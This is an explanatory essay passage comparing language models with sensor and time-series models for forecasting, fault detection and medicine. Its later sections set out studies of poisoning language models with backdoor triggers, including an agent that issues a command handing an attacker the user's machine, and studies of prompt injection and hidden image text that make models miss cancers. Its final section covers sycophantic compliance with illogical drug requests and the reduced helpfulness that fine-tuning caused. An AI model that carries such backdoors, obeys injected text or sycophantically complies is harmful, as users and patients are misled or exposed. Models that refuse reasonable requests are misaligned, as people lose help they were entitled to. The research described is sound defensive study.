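Researchers have also tested general language models on forecasting, with the readings written out as text. Ahamed and colleagues used ten datasets from one such test, *TFRBench* (2026), to evaluate their own system, STRIDE. The datasets cover subjects from solar power to taxi rides. The scores below are each model's error divided by the error of a naive forecast that repeats an earlier value, so lower is better, and a score above 1 is worse than the naive forecast. The datasets in the first column resemble STRIDE's training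 data, and those in the second do not.

| Model | Five similar datasets | Five different datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.765 | 0.778 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.854 | 1.408 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.464 | 1.204 |
| ARIMA | 0.939 | 1.788 |
| STRIDE, using Chronos-2 | 0.615 | 0.724 |

Chronos-2 clearly beat both general models. STRIDE, which gives Chronos-2 added input from a language model, did better still. During training, Gemini receives both the past and the actual future of a series and writes an explanation of what happened. A small language model then learns to write similar explanations from the past alone, and Chronos-2 receives a summary of the small model's internal state as an extra input. Ahamed and colleagues report that further training on the numbers alone helped less, as did pairing each series with the wrong explanation. This is better evidence for language models in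 forecasting than the systems Tan and colleagues tested by removing components provide, though it comes from STRIDE's own developers.

*WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite ranking when the task was to predict the effect of a change in settings, which operators often want to know. Its 37,665 tasks come from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. The history in a task might show how the pressure in a pipe responded when demand rose by 20% and then by 50%. In half of the design, the future repeats one of these changes, and in the other half it goes beyond them, for example to a rise of 100%. The score is the reduction in error compared with a forecast that repeats the last reading.

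| Model | All tasks | Change seen before | Change beyond the past range | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.5% | 84.8% | 50.3% | 270 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0% | 84.3% | 42.6% | 355 |
| TimesFM-3 | 61.6% | about 75% | about 42% | 0.4 |
| TS-ICL (time-series model) | 61.3% | 80.4% | 23.6% | 0.08 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 42.9% | 65.0% | 6.7% | 0.07 |
| Linear regression | 26.2% | 49.0% | −6.7% | 0.002 |

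Chronos-2 scored 50.8% overall, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it had beaten the same Gemini model on *TFRBench*. The most likely explanation is that *TFRBench* mostly tests how well a model predicts the way a series will continue, while *WhatIf-Bench* tests whether it can work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. A general model can do this by reasoning in words, and Gemini's score rose from 58.2% to 70.0% when Ashok and colleagues let it reason for longer. So a model trained mostly on human writing can predict a physical system's response better than one trained on time series, at least in simulation.

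The advantage disappears in more complicated cases. When one setting moved beyond its past range, Claude and Gemini both scored about 75%. When five moved at once, they scored 19% and 15%, while t0-gamma, the best time-series model overall, scored 27%. The benchmark also leaves out some difficulties of real equipment. Ashok and colleagues used formulas to add the effects of the settings to the simulators' output, and each effect pushes the result in only one direction. A real pump may deliver more water as it speeds up, until bubbles form inside it and the flow drops. The language models' slowness matters less for planning than for monitoring, because an engineer can wait five minutes for an answer about next month's settings but not for a warning that a turbine is overheating.

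### Predicting a computing cluster from its logs

Google has had more success with text in managing its own computers. Its scheduling system, Borg, assigns jobs to machines in large clusters. In *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression*, Akhauri, Lewandowski and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict how much useful work a cluster would do per unit of computing resource. Google already had a detailed simulation that could calculate this from saved states of real clusters, but each run took 1 to 18 hours.

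The network reads a text file that lists the cluster's name, the time, the scheduler's settings, the types of machine and how well various jobs run on them. It writes its prediction as tokens. For example, plus, 7, 2, 5 and "times $10^{-1}$" give 72.5. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings averaged 0.9 and reached 0.99. After training on eight sets of records, the network adapted to a new set with only 512 examples.

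Akhauri and colleagues' explanation for this success is that the text preserves information that a table would lose. Most prediction methods need a fixed list of columns, but clusters have different numbers of jobs and machines, and new types of machine keep arriving. If a method sees only part of the information, $\phi(x)$, about a cluster's full state $x$, its average squared error can't fall below the variation that remains:

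$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(\phi(x)))^2\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid\phi(x))\big]$$

Suppose two clusters have identical settings but different machines, and their productivity is 800 and 960. A method given only the settings can do no better than predict 880 for both, which gives a squared error of 6,400 for each. A model also given the list of machines can distinguish the two clusters.

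This inequality also explains the paper's headline claim of an error 100 times lower than tabular methods. Akhauri and colleagues compared their network with the best score any method could get from the scheduler's settings alone, not with a well-built table containing the other information. The result shows the value of more information, and text was a convenient way to provide it. They also shuffled each cluster's records before dividing them into training and test data, so the adaptation to new records is better evidence of transfer than the 0.99.

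The text-only network had never trained on ordinary language. It had only 60 million weights, which started at random, and performance levelled off at around 100 million weights. Its text consisted largely of measurements, and nearly all of it came from software that recorded what the machines were doing, so there was little room for the rumours and false beliefs that critics of text training worry about. The network's success is therefore evidence against the idea that text is a poor format for industrial data, but it is not evidence about whether books and websites teach a model how machines work.

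The data also suited the format. Each prediction concerned a whole cluster over a period of time, whereas vibration sensors produce thousands of readings per second. A full file still averaged about 270,000 characters, and the network could read only about 2,000 tokens, so the researchers put the most important information first and cut off what did not fit.

### The same bearing in training and test

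Many fault detectors for bearings are tested on recordings from Case Western Reserve University, where researchers deliberately damaged bearings, fitted them to a motor and recorded the vibration under four loads. Published methods often identify the damage in these recordings correctly more than 99% of the time.

The usual way of preparing recordings of damaged bearings makes the test far too easy. A researcher might cut a ten-second recording, taken at 12,000 readings a second, into 100 pieces of 1,200 readings each, then put a random 80% of the pieces in the training set and the rest in the test set. The test pieces then come from the same damaged bearing, in the same mounting, a fraction of a second before or after pieces the model trained on. The model can do well on the test by recognising that particular bearing, without learning what such damage generally sounds like.

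Researchers often overlap the pieces to get more of them, which makes the problem worse. If each piece shares half its readings with the piece before and half with the piece after, a test piece has no readings in the training data only when both of its neighbours are also in the test set. With a random 20% test set, the chance of this is $0.2\times0.2=0.04$, so about 96% of the test pieces contain readings that are also in the training data.

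Testing on a different load doesn't fully solve the problem, because the Case Western recordings use the same bearings at all four loads. For a sound test, researchers must put all recordings of a given bearing in either the training set or the test set, and accuracy generally falls when they do. Using the same bearings in both sets is the same mistake as the random splits that Zhao and Ting criticised in astronomy.

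#### New speeds and new machines

A model that has learned something real about a fault may still fail when the machine runs at a different speed. When a ball passes over a crack, it produces a small knock. For a simple ball bearing, the number of knocks per second depends on whether the crack is in the outer or the inner ring:

$$f_{\text{outer}}=\frac{n}{2}\left(1-\frac{d}{D}\right)f_{\text{shaft}},\qquad f_{\text{inner}}=\frac{n}{2}\left(1+\frac{d}{D}\right)f_{\text{shaft}}$$

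where $n$ is the number of balls, $d$ is their diameter, $D$ is the diameter of the circle on which their centres lie, and $f_{\text{shaft}}$ is the number of turns per second.

In a bearing with nine balls and $d/D=0.2$, a cracked outer ring produces $3.6\times30=108$ knocks a second at 30 turns a second. A cracked inner ring produces the same rate at 20 turns a second, because $5.4\times20=108$. A model trained only on data from the higher speed could learn to classify 108 knocks a second as a cracked outer ring, and would then misdiagnose a cracked inner ring at the lower speed.

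An engineer can remove this confusion by dividing the frequency by the shaft's speed. At any speed, an outer crack in this bearing gives 3.6 knocks per turn and an inner one 5.4. As with the orbit models, a little physics supplied by people can do what more data from the same conditions can't. But dividing by speed doesn't correct for another machine's resonances and background noise, or for a sensor that may be mounted somewhere else. Every model's score on *WhatIf-Bench* fell when settings went beyond their past range, which suggests that even the newest time-series models don't overcome such changes by themselves.

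### NASA's simulated engines

Tests of remaining-life models rely heavily on turbofan data that NASA released in 2008. The readings come from a simulator, which runs each engine from a healthy state to failure and records 21 sensor values per flight. Researchers use simulated engines because airlines replace parts before they fail, which makes real records of failure rare. But models trained on this data learn how damage grows according to the simulator's equations, just as Walrus learned how fluids behave from simulations.

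NASA's data avoid the problem with the bearings, because the test engines are different from the training engines. In the simplest of the four sets, all engines fly under one operating condition and develop one type of fault. The hardest set has six conditions and two fault types. Even in that set, the test engines have the same simulated design as the training engines, so a good score is evidence that a model transfers to another engine of that type, but not to a different type or a real fleet.

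The usual score penalises late warnings more than early ones. If $e$ is the predicted remaining life minus the true one, in flights, the penalty for an engine is

$$s(e)=\begin{cases}e^{-e/13}-1 & \text{if the prediction is too short}\\ e^{\,e/10}-1 & \text{if it is too long}\end{cases}$$

where the base of each power is the constant 2.718. An estimate ten flights too short costs 1.2, and one ten flights too long costs 1.7. An estimate 60 flights too long costs 402, more than twice the combined cost of 99 engines with estimates ten flights too long. This makes sense for safety, but it means that one bad prediction can decide a model's rank.

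Researchers also commonly cap the target at about 125 remaining flights, because a healthy engine's sensors give little sign of when it will fail. If an engine has 200 flights left and a model predicts 125, the prediction has zero error under the cap. The cap is reasonable for a warning system but less useful to an airline planning next year's repairs. A low average error on these data therefore doesn't show that a model can predict how long an ordinary engine will last.

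### Language models that call sensor models

Companies can also divide the work between the two kinds of model. In IBM's *Beyond language*, Anuradha Bhamidipaty, an engineer who works on models of physical equipment, describes a system in which language models read manuals, clean maintenance records and write summaries, while models trained on operating data make forecasts and compare possible repairs. She argues that a false equipment state that triggers a repair is more serious than a false reference in a summary, which is an inconvenience.

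IBM researchers have built two benchmarks for this work. *AssetOpsBench* gives a language-model agent maintenance tasks that require it to fetch readings, run time-series models, connect symptoms with possible failures and handle work orders. *FailureSensorIQ* asks multiple-choice questions about which sensors can reveal which failures. A language model may learn much of what it needs to answer them from manuals, and it may also pick up clues from their wording, as with the X-ray questions. An agent needs this knowledge to choose a sensor, but it must also use the sensor's readings correctly.

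When a language model uses a sensor model, the language model's errors can still affect the result. Suppose an agent picks the right machine and dates 95% of the time and the right tool 95% of the time, the sensor model detects the fault in 90% of cases, and the agent reports its output correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all four steps succeed $0.95^3\times0.90$, or about 77%, of the time. A better language model would improve three of the four steps, but it couldn't make up for a sensor model that had never learned to recognise the fault on that type of machine. Software can also check some of the steps, for example by refusing to run a model on readings from the wrong pump.

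### What world-model companies have demonstrated

Companies that build world models want to use them to control machines as well as forecast their readings. LeCun tells Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that AMI Labs' models could control manufacturing plants, jet engines and chemical processes. He gives no results from any of them, and IBM's article reports that he thinks commercial applications could take years.

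A more concrete example is a system that IBM worked on with Sund & Bælt, the Danish company that manages the Øresund Bridge and other infrastructure. It combines sensors with a digital twin, a computer model of a real structure that engineers update with sensor readings. Bhamidipaty says the system streamlined inspections and helped the company repair things before they failed. IBM gives no figures for failures avoided or money saved, and the system is not evidence for LeCun's architecture. IBM also describes more general frameworks that simulate thousands of possible histories for a piece of equipment, but it reports no test of them against a time-series model or an experienced engineer.

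DirectIndustry's *Learning Like Humans* mentions other uses, including Covariant's work with warehouse robots and Nvidia's use of simulations to train robots and self-driving cars. These are closer to practical use than AMI Labs' plans, but the article gives no measured results for them and describes them as still largely industrial niches.

The article also reports an argument by Gilles Babinet, a French entrepreneur, that world models should produce far fewer hallucinations because reality limits their possible outputs. A fault detector that can output only "healthy" or "damaged" can't invent a reference or recommend a part that doesn't exist, but it can still label a cracked bearing healthy, an error that can stop a production line. To support Babinet's claim for industry, a company would have to publish how often its model misses faults and raises false alarms on machines that were not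 in its training data.

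## False data in the training set

The pneumonia network learned to recognise hospitals by accident, and the pathology models learned to recognise dyes the same way. Someone who wanted a model to fail could also plant a misleading signal on purpose, which is called data poisoning. The case against training on text looks strongest here, because language models learn much of what they know from the web, where anyone can publish, while few people can alter a telescope archive or a hospital's store of scans.

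Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) says that much text would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public collection of training data. In July 2026, Victoria Graf and colleagues found that poisoned text can get through realistic versions of the process that collects web pages for training, according to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

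These findings concern open sources, but text can also come from closed archives, and V-JEPA 2's video came from the open internet. To learn whether text itself makes a model easier to corrupt, we need to compare how much false data it takes to corrupt each kind of model once an attacker has access to the training data.

### False articles about vaccines

In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues trained language models on data that contained medical misinformation. In one test they replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines. According to their account, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the false tokens came from 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate, and they increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8%. By the common rule of 20 training tokens per weight, 100 billion tokens would suit a model of about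 5 billion weights, which is much smaller than the leading chatbots.

The increase is modest either way. If a clean model gave harmful answers to 20% of the test prompts, the poisoned one would give them to 21% if the increase is relative, or to 24.8% if it is in percentage points. The prompts were also adversarial, so ordinary patients' questions might lead to fewer harmful answers.

More worryingly, the most popular public benchmarks could not detect the poisoned models, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where Alber's team works. If only a model's answers about vaccines were damaged, its score would hardly change on a medical exam with few questions on that subject.

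The team's remedy checks a model's answers instead of its training data. It compares the medical claims in an answer with a knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives its F1 score as 85.7%. This score combines the share of harmful content that the check catches, $R$, with the share of its alarms that are correct, $P$:

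$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Solving for $P$ gives about 80%, so roughly one alarm in five was false. In everyday use the proportion of false alarms would probably be much higher, because most of a model's answers are harmless. If half the answers in the simulation were harmful, the check must have flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if only 1% of a deployed model's answers were harmful, about 24 of every 25 alarms would be false. The check also can't evaluate claims about drugs missing from the database.

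### Two hundred and fifty documents

Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, studied how the amount of poisoned data needed to corrupt a model changes with the model's size. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data. The documents trained the model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase, known as the trigger.

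The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is

$$\text{perplexity}=e^{L}$$

where $L$ is the average loss per token, calculated as in language-model training. Text in which every token was one of 50 equally likely choices has a perplexity of 50. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of a model's output by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every size. With 100, the attack failed.

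The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but corrupting them took no more poisoned documents. The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose $n_{\text{false}}$ documents continue a phrase in one way and $n_{\text{true}}$ documents continue it in another. A language model reduces its loss most by giving the false continuation the probability

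$$p=\frac{n_{\text{false}}}{n_{\text{false}}+n_{\text{true}}}$$

The trigger appears only in poisoned documents, so $n_{\text{true}}$ is zero and $p$ is 1, however much other text there is. The model still needs enough examples to learn the pattern, which would explain why 100 weren't enough. Vaccines are different because many people write accurately about them. With 2,000 false articles and 18,000 accurate ones, $p$ is 10%, and doubling the accurate articles lowers it to about 5%. Souly and colleagues tested only secret triggers, but if this reasoning is right, a fixed number of documents may be enough to plant one without being enough to change a model's output on a well-known subject.

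Gibberish is also more of a nuisance than a danger. The team repeated the experiment with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this effect. The team induced a more harmful behaviour by poisoning the fine-tuning data, which taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with dangerous requests that contained a trigger. For Llama, increasing the clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. But an attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, which developers usually keep private.

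Anthropic acknowledges that the 250-document result may not hold for larger models, or for behaviours such as writing unsafe code or ignoring safeguards, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. The experiments also left open whether a trigger planted at the start of training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic adds that attackers' main difficulty has always been getting their pages into the training data, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

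### A harmful behaviour that survived later training

A year later, Hu and colleagues partly answered the question about harmful behaviour. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. They then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that carry out tasks on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agents sometimes issued a command that would have given an attacker control of the user's machine.

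The team tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a kind of text that could occur naturally in the victim's own requests. For each test prompt, they ran the agent 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the harmful command at least once.

| Model size | Naturally occurring trigger | Rare string |
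|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts makes the percentages much higher than the risk in a single use. If every prompt were equally likely to produce the harmful command, a chance of about 8% per attempt would give the 92.7%, since $1-0.92^{32}\approx0.93$. The true average could be higher, because some prompts may trigger the command far more often than others. Even at 8%, an attacker whose trigger comes up several thousand times would get the harmful command hundreds of times.

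The poisoning did not show in ordinary use. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. On general tests before agent training, the largest poisoned model scored 58.5% and an unpoisoned model scored 58.3%.

The success rate depended heavily on the amount of poison, however. Hu and colleagues reduced the amount for the largest model, using the rare string and one training run at each level. The agent issued the command on 20% of prompts at 0.1% poison (about 500,000 documents) and on 1.4% at 0.0005% (2,500 documents). Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to produce gibberish reliably. Their result therefore doesn't carry over to this harmful behaviour, although the agent still issued the command on some prompts at every level tested.

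Larger models were more vulnerable in these tests, and Hu and colleagues expect the leading models to be at least as vulnerable, but that is a long extrapolation from 4 billion weights. All three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, whereas developers usually train larger models on more text. Many developers now add a stage of training on selected high-quality text, and nobody knows how well the poison would survive it.

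### The same poison in scans

Much of the alarm over a share as small as 0.001% comes from the size of text collections. In a set of 100,000 scans, that share is one scan. The table compares shares with numbers of items for several collections.

| Training data | 0.001% of it | 250 items as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens, in articles like Alber's | 2,000 articles | 0.0001% |
| 260 billion tokens, in documents like Souly's | About 1,550 documents | 0.00016% |
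| AstroPT's 8.7 million galaxy images | 87 images | 0.003% |
| 1 million scans | 10 scans | 0.025% |
| 100,000 scans | 1 scan | 0.25% |
| 10,000 scans | None | 2.5% |

Image models may be about as easy to poison as language models if the number of false items matters more than their share of the training set. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 studies of AI security and reached roughly this conclusion. It reports that 100 to 500 poisoned images, in training sets of 10,000 to 1 million, were enough to make the image networks common in radiology and pathology give the wrong output for 70–95% of images with a trigger. Developers usually train on each image several times, so 250 false images shown in three to five rounds influence the network 750 to 1,250 times.

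Most of this evidence comes from laboratory tests on everyday photographs, with only some medical images, so it is a poor guide to the success rate in a working hospital. The counts of poisoned images are close to Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, although an image and a web page aren't equivalent units. These results don't support the idea that a network is harder to corrupt because it learns from pixels. A trigger in an image can work for the same reason as one in text, since the clean images contain nothing to contradict it.

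Far fewer people can add false scans to a training set than can publish false text on the web. Abtahi and colleagues list those who could add false scans in the course of their normal work, including radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators. A large hospital network may employ thousands of such people, but it knows who they are. Their review also describes a hypothetical group of outsiders who corrupt a health system's records by posing as patients. It roughly estimates that this would cost $20,000 to $200,000 and take over a year. Alber and colleagues' false articles cost $5, though getting them into a developer's training data would take more work.

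An insider may also be harder to catch than a stranger on the web, because coworkers trust the data. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that hospitals would typically take 6 to 12 months, and sometimes years, to discover the poisoning. These estimates are expert judgements about hypothetical attacks, and the review includes no real case.

### Poisoned sensor readings

Researchers have studied poisoning of time-series models less, and mostly in a different form. Early studies dealt with classifiers, for example of heart signals or human movement. *BACKTIME* (2024) extended poisoning to models that forecast several related series. The poisoned forecaster works normally until a certain pattern appears in the recent readings, then predicts values the attacker chose in advance. *BadTime* (2025) credits *BACKTIME* as the first attack of this kind and extends it to longer forecasts.

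These experiments used far more poisoned data than the text studies. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) describes tests on road-traffic data in which researchers altered 30% of the variables at 3% of the time points. For a machine that records one reading a minute, 3% of a year is about 15,800 time points.

These results do not show that sensor models are thousands of times harder to poison. The 3% is not a measured minimum, because the researchers copied it from *BACKTIME* to compare methods. Their attack also had a harder goal than producing gibberish, since the forecast had to follow a particular curve. A fair comparison would plant equally simple behaviours in a language model and a forecaster, then reduce the poisoned data in each until the attack failed.

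Some of these attacks also assume more access than an outsider is likely to have. *TimeGuard* (2026), which presents a defence for forecasting models, objects that *BadTime* requires control over every input variable, although the variables usually come from several sources. A power company's forecaster might combine its own turbine readings with a weather service's temperatures and a grid operator's demand figures. Someone who broke into one of these systems could alter only part of the data. A language model's training data also come from many sources, but a single web page can contain a complete false claim.

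### Labels bring text back in

If a model also learns from labels, the labels need protection as well as the measurements. People usually write the labels or use software to extract them from reports, as with the X-rays in Zech and colleagues' study, so errors in the text become errors in the image model.

Accidental errors of this kind can far outnumber the false items in a poisoning experiment. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 patients have pneumonia, and the software is 99% accurate in reading their X-ray reports. It labels 10 of the patients with pneumonia as healthy and 990 of the healthy patients as having pneumonia. Half of the 1,980 X-rays labelled "pneumonia" then come from healthy patients.

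A network can often tolerate random labeling mistakes, because they affect all kinds of X-rays and partly cancel out. Mistakes that coincide with something visible in the X-rays do more harm. For example, if the software misreads a stock phrase used at one clinic as a diagnosis of pneumonia, and that clinic's machine leaves a distinctive mark on its X-rays, the network will learn to treat the mark as a sign of pneumonia. An attacker who could edit the clinic's reports could produce the same result without altering the X-rays, so the written reports need as much protection as the scans.

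Public labelling can be hard to corrupt. If 28 of 40 Galaxy Zoo volunteers see a weak bar and the other 12 see none, someone would have to add 17 dishonest votes to reverse the majority. Doing this for 250 such galaxies would take 4,250 votes. On the web, by contrast, a single author can write an article that ends up in a training collection without anyone else's agreement.

### Records of origin

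Developers can partly protect against false data by recording where each item came from and who has changed it. Sackley argues in *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance* that developers have worked hard on checking finished models but largely ignored the supply of data used to build them.

An example from Abtahi and colleagues shows how much such records could help. Fifty hospitals each contribute 20,000 scans to a shared collection, and one of them also contributes 250 poisoned scans. These make up 1 in 4,000 scans in the collection but about 1 in 80 from that hospital. If the hospital comes under suspicion, an auditor who draws 100 of its scans at random has a 72% chance of including at least one poisoned scan, compared with about 2.5% for 100 scans drawn from the whole collection. Once the auditor recognises a poisoned scan, the developers can remove everything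 from the same source and retrain the model.

Hospital archives often lack records of origin, according to Abtahi and colleagues. Privacy law also makes hospitals reluctant to search for suspicious patterns across patients, even where it permits such searches. A record of origin shows only who supplied a scan, so if a trusted technician enters a false scan, its record will still look valid.

### Filtering

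Filters try to remove false or suspicious items before training. If an attack needs 250 items to get through and a filter catches a share $r$ of them, the attacker has to submit

$$n=\frac{250}{1-r}$$

items. A filter that catches 90% raises the number to 2,500, and one that catches 99% raises it to 25,000. At Alber and colleagues' prices, 25,000 false articles would cost about $63. A technician who tried to enter 25,000 false scans would probably attract attention long before finishing. The same filter therefore protects a closed archive much better than it protects the web.

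Real filters may also catch fewer poisoned documents than these examples assume. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the most effective poisoned documents read like ordinary technical writing, so a filter has little to detect. Hu and colleagues also cite work by Wassim Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned to respond to a trigger that never appeared in the training data, so searching the data for the trigger could not have found it. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to restrict what a finished agent can do, for instance by having a person approve risky commands.

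Anthropic nevertheless thinks poisoning somewhat favours the defender. The attacker has to choose the false documents first, and the developer can then examine both the data and the finished model. This helps only if the developer knows what to look for. A poisoned model would have passed both Alber and colleagues' benchmarks and Hu and colleagues' general tests.

### Physical limits and second instruments

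Measurements allow checks that most text doesn't. Water pressure in a pipe can't jump tenfold and back within a millisecond without some physical cause, so software can reject readings that show this. Engineers can also compare two sensors that measure the same thing. If their random errors have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, a reasonable rule is to investigate whenever

$$|x_1-x_2|>3\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$$

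For two thermometers, each with a standard deviation of 1°C, the threshold is about 4.2°C. An attacker who controls only one thermometer's records has to keep every change small enough to stay below it. To make larger changes, the attacker must alter both sets of records consistently, which is harder if different organisations keep them.

Astronomers can make similar comparisons between telescopes. Someone who altered a galaxy's image in one survey would make it inconsistent with images from other surveys, and perhaps with the galaxy's spectrum. A model like AION-1, which predicts one instrument's data from another's, might flag the mismatch. But this would not catch a small change within the normal range of noise, which may be enough for a trigger.

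Physical checks also cannot detect a false label, because an X-ray of a tumour labelled "healthy" is still a physically correct X-ray. Doctors could check the label with a biopsy, but patients whom a radiologist has cleared rarely have one. Abtahi and colleagues suggest comparing each new version of a scan model with earlier versions and with other companies' models, and asking radiologists to review the cases where the results differ. Nobody has yet validated this proposal, and it would fail if all the models had been trained on the same false labels.

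The knowledge graph is the nearest equivalent for text, since it provides a second source against which a model's claims can be checked. But it covers only settled facts, and its entries come from what people have written. Carefully controlling the training data also can't protect a language model from false material it reads later, including prompt injections. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes this risk as often more pressing than data poisoning for medical tools that retrieve documents or act as agents.

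## False inputs during use

A model trained entirely on accurate data can still give false answers if someone tampers with its inputs after training. An attacker with no access to the training data may be able to do this just by changing a document that a chatbot will read, a scan on its way to a classifier, or the signal from a pressure sensor.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A chatbot that summarises a letter for a doctor receives its developer's instructions, the doctor's request and the letter as one sequence of tokens. It then calculates

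$$p(\text{next token}\mid\text{developer's instructions},\ \text{doctor's request},\ \text{letter})$$

The network processes all three in the same way, so a sentence in the letter can affect the summary just as an instruction would, which makes prompt injection possible. Developers can mark the start and end of the letter and train the model to ignore any orders inside it. But the marks are tokens too, and the training only makes the model less likely to follow such orders.

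Databases used to have a similar problem, in which text that a visitor typed into a web page could run as a command. Engineers solved it by sending commands and text to the database separately. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models may never get an equivalent fix because they have no built-in distinction between instructions and data.

A scan classifier doesn't have this weakness. The pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues trained can only return a probability, and its training never rewarded it for acting on words. If someone wrote "this patient is healthy" across an X-ray, the shapes of the letters might change the probability, as a metal token can, but the words' meaning would have no effect.

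Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* applies the same reasoning to traffic cameras. A general model might overlook a car if someone held up a sign telling it to, so a narrow model that only reads number plates may be safer. This is a good security argument for narrow models, but it applies equally to those trained on text, such as the maintenance-note classifier.

This weakness can be severe in chatbots. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated 216 conversations between patients and commercial language models. Half of the conversations contained a prompt injection, and 94.4% of these attacks succeeded. The most dangerous scenarios included recommending drugs such as thalidomide, which causes birth defects, to pregnant patients.

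### Hidden text in medical images

Vision-language models can also read text inside an image. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested four of these models on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. The images were CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, endoscopy pictures, skin photographs and microscope slides. In 594 attacks, they added text to the prompt or an image instructing the model to overlook the cancer.

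| Model | Cancers missed, no added text | Cancers missed, added text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

For GPT-4o and Reka Core, text that a person would hardly notice did about as much harm as large, clear text. Faint text had less effect on the Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed 14% of the cancers with faint text, compared with 35% with no added text. Faint text is unlikely to improve a diagnosis, so this difference shows how much the results can vary with only 18 patients.

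Every patient in that study had cancer, so it couldn't show whether hidden text also causes false alarms. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested for both kinds of error on 100 short clips of surgery. The models had to do tasks such as finding a needle or recognising the stage of an operation.

| Model | Accuracy, no attack | False text in the prompt | False text throughout the video |
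|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% |

In a separate test, a caption falsely reported bleeding in ten clips that showed none, and Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 70% to 3%. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the model must have followed the caption nearly every time. Captions that falsely denied bleeding also misled all four models.

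Separating instructions from data wouldn't solve this problem, because a false caption about bleeding is a statement rather than an order. A model could correctly treat the caption as data and still treat it as true. A surgeon might also take it as true if it seemed to come from the equipment. The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may be different for current models.

### Pressure from the user

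Users can also give a model false inputs openly. Language models tend to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy. The effect resembles corruption, even if the user means no harm.

*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with requests that made no sense. Each one claimed that a drug had new side effects and asked for a note telling people to take the same drug under another name instead, as with Tylenol and acetaminophen. Earlier tests had shown that the models could match such names almost perfectly.

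GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini nevertheless complied with all 50 requests, and Llama 3 8B complied with 47. Llama 3 70B did best, rejecting 21. Chen and colleagues then told the models that they could refuse and reminded them to recall the drug's names first. GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 94% of the requests for the right reason, while GPT-4o-mini rejected 62%. The reminder is hard to use because a developer has to know in advance which fact the user will get wrong.

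Fine-tuning on 300 such requests worked better. On cancer drugs not among the examples, GPT-4o-mini's rejection rate rose from 12% to 100% and Llama 3 8B's from 30% to 99%. But the fine-tuned models also became less useful. GPT-4o-mini complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and Llama 3 8B with 12.

Chen and colleagues call this a successful balance, which seems generous. The reasonable requests included notices about real drug recalls, and a manufacturing fault can make one brand unsafe while the generic version remains safe. An earlier version of the paper, *Wait, but Tylenol is Acetaminophen…* (2024), reported that both models complied with all 20 reasonable requests, so it is uncertain how much the fine-tuning reduced compliance with them.

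#### Results for current models

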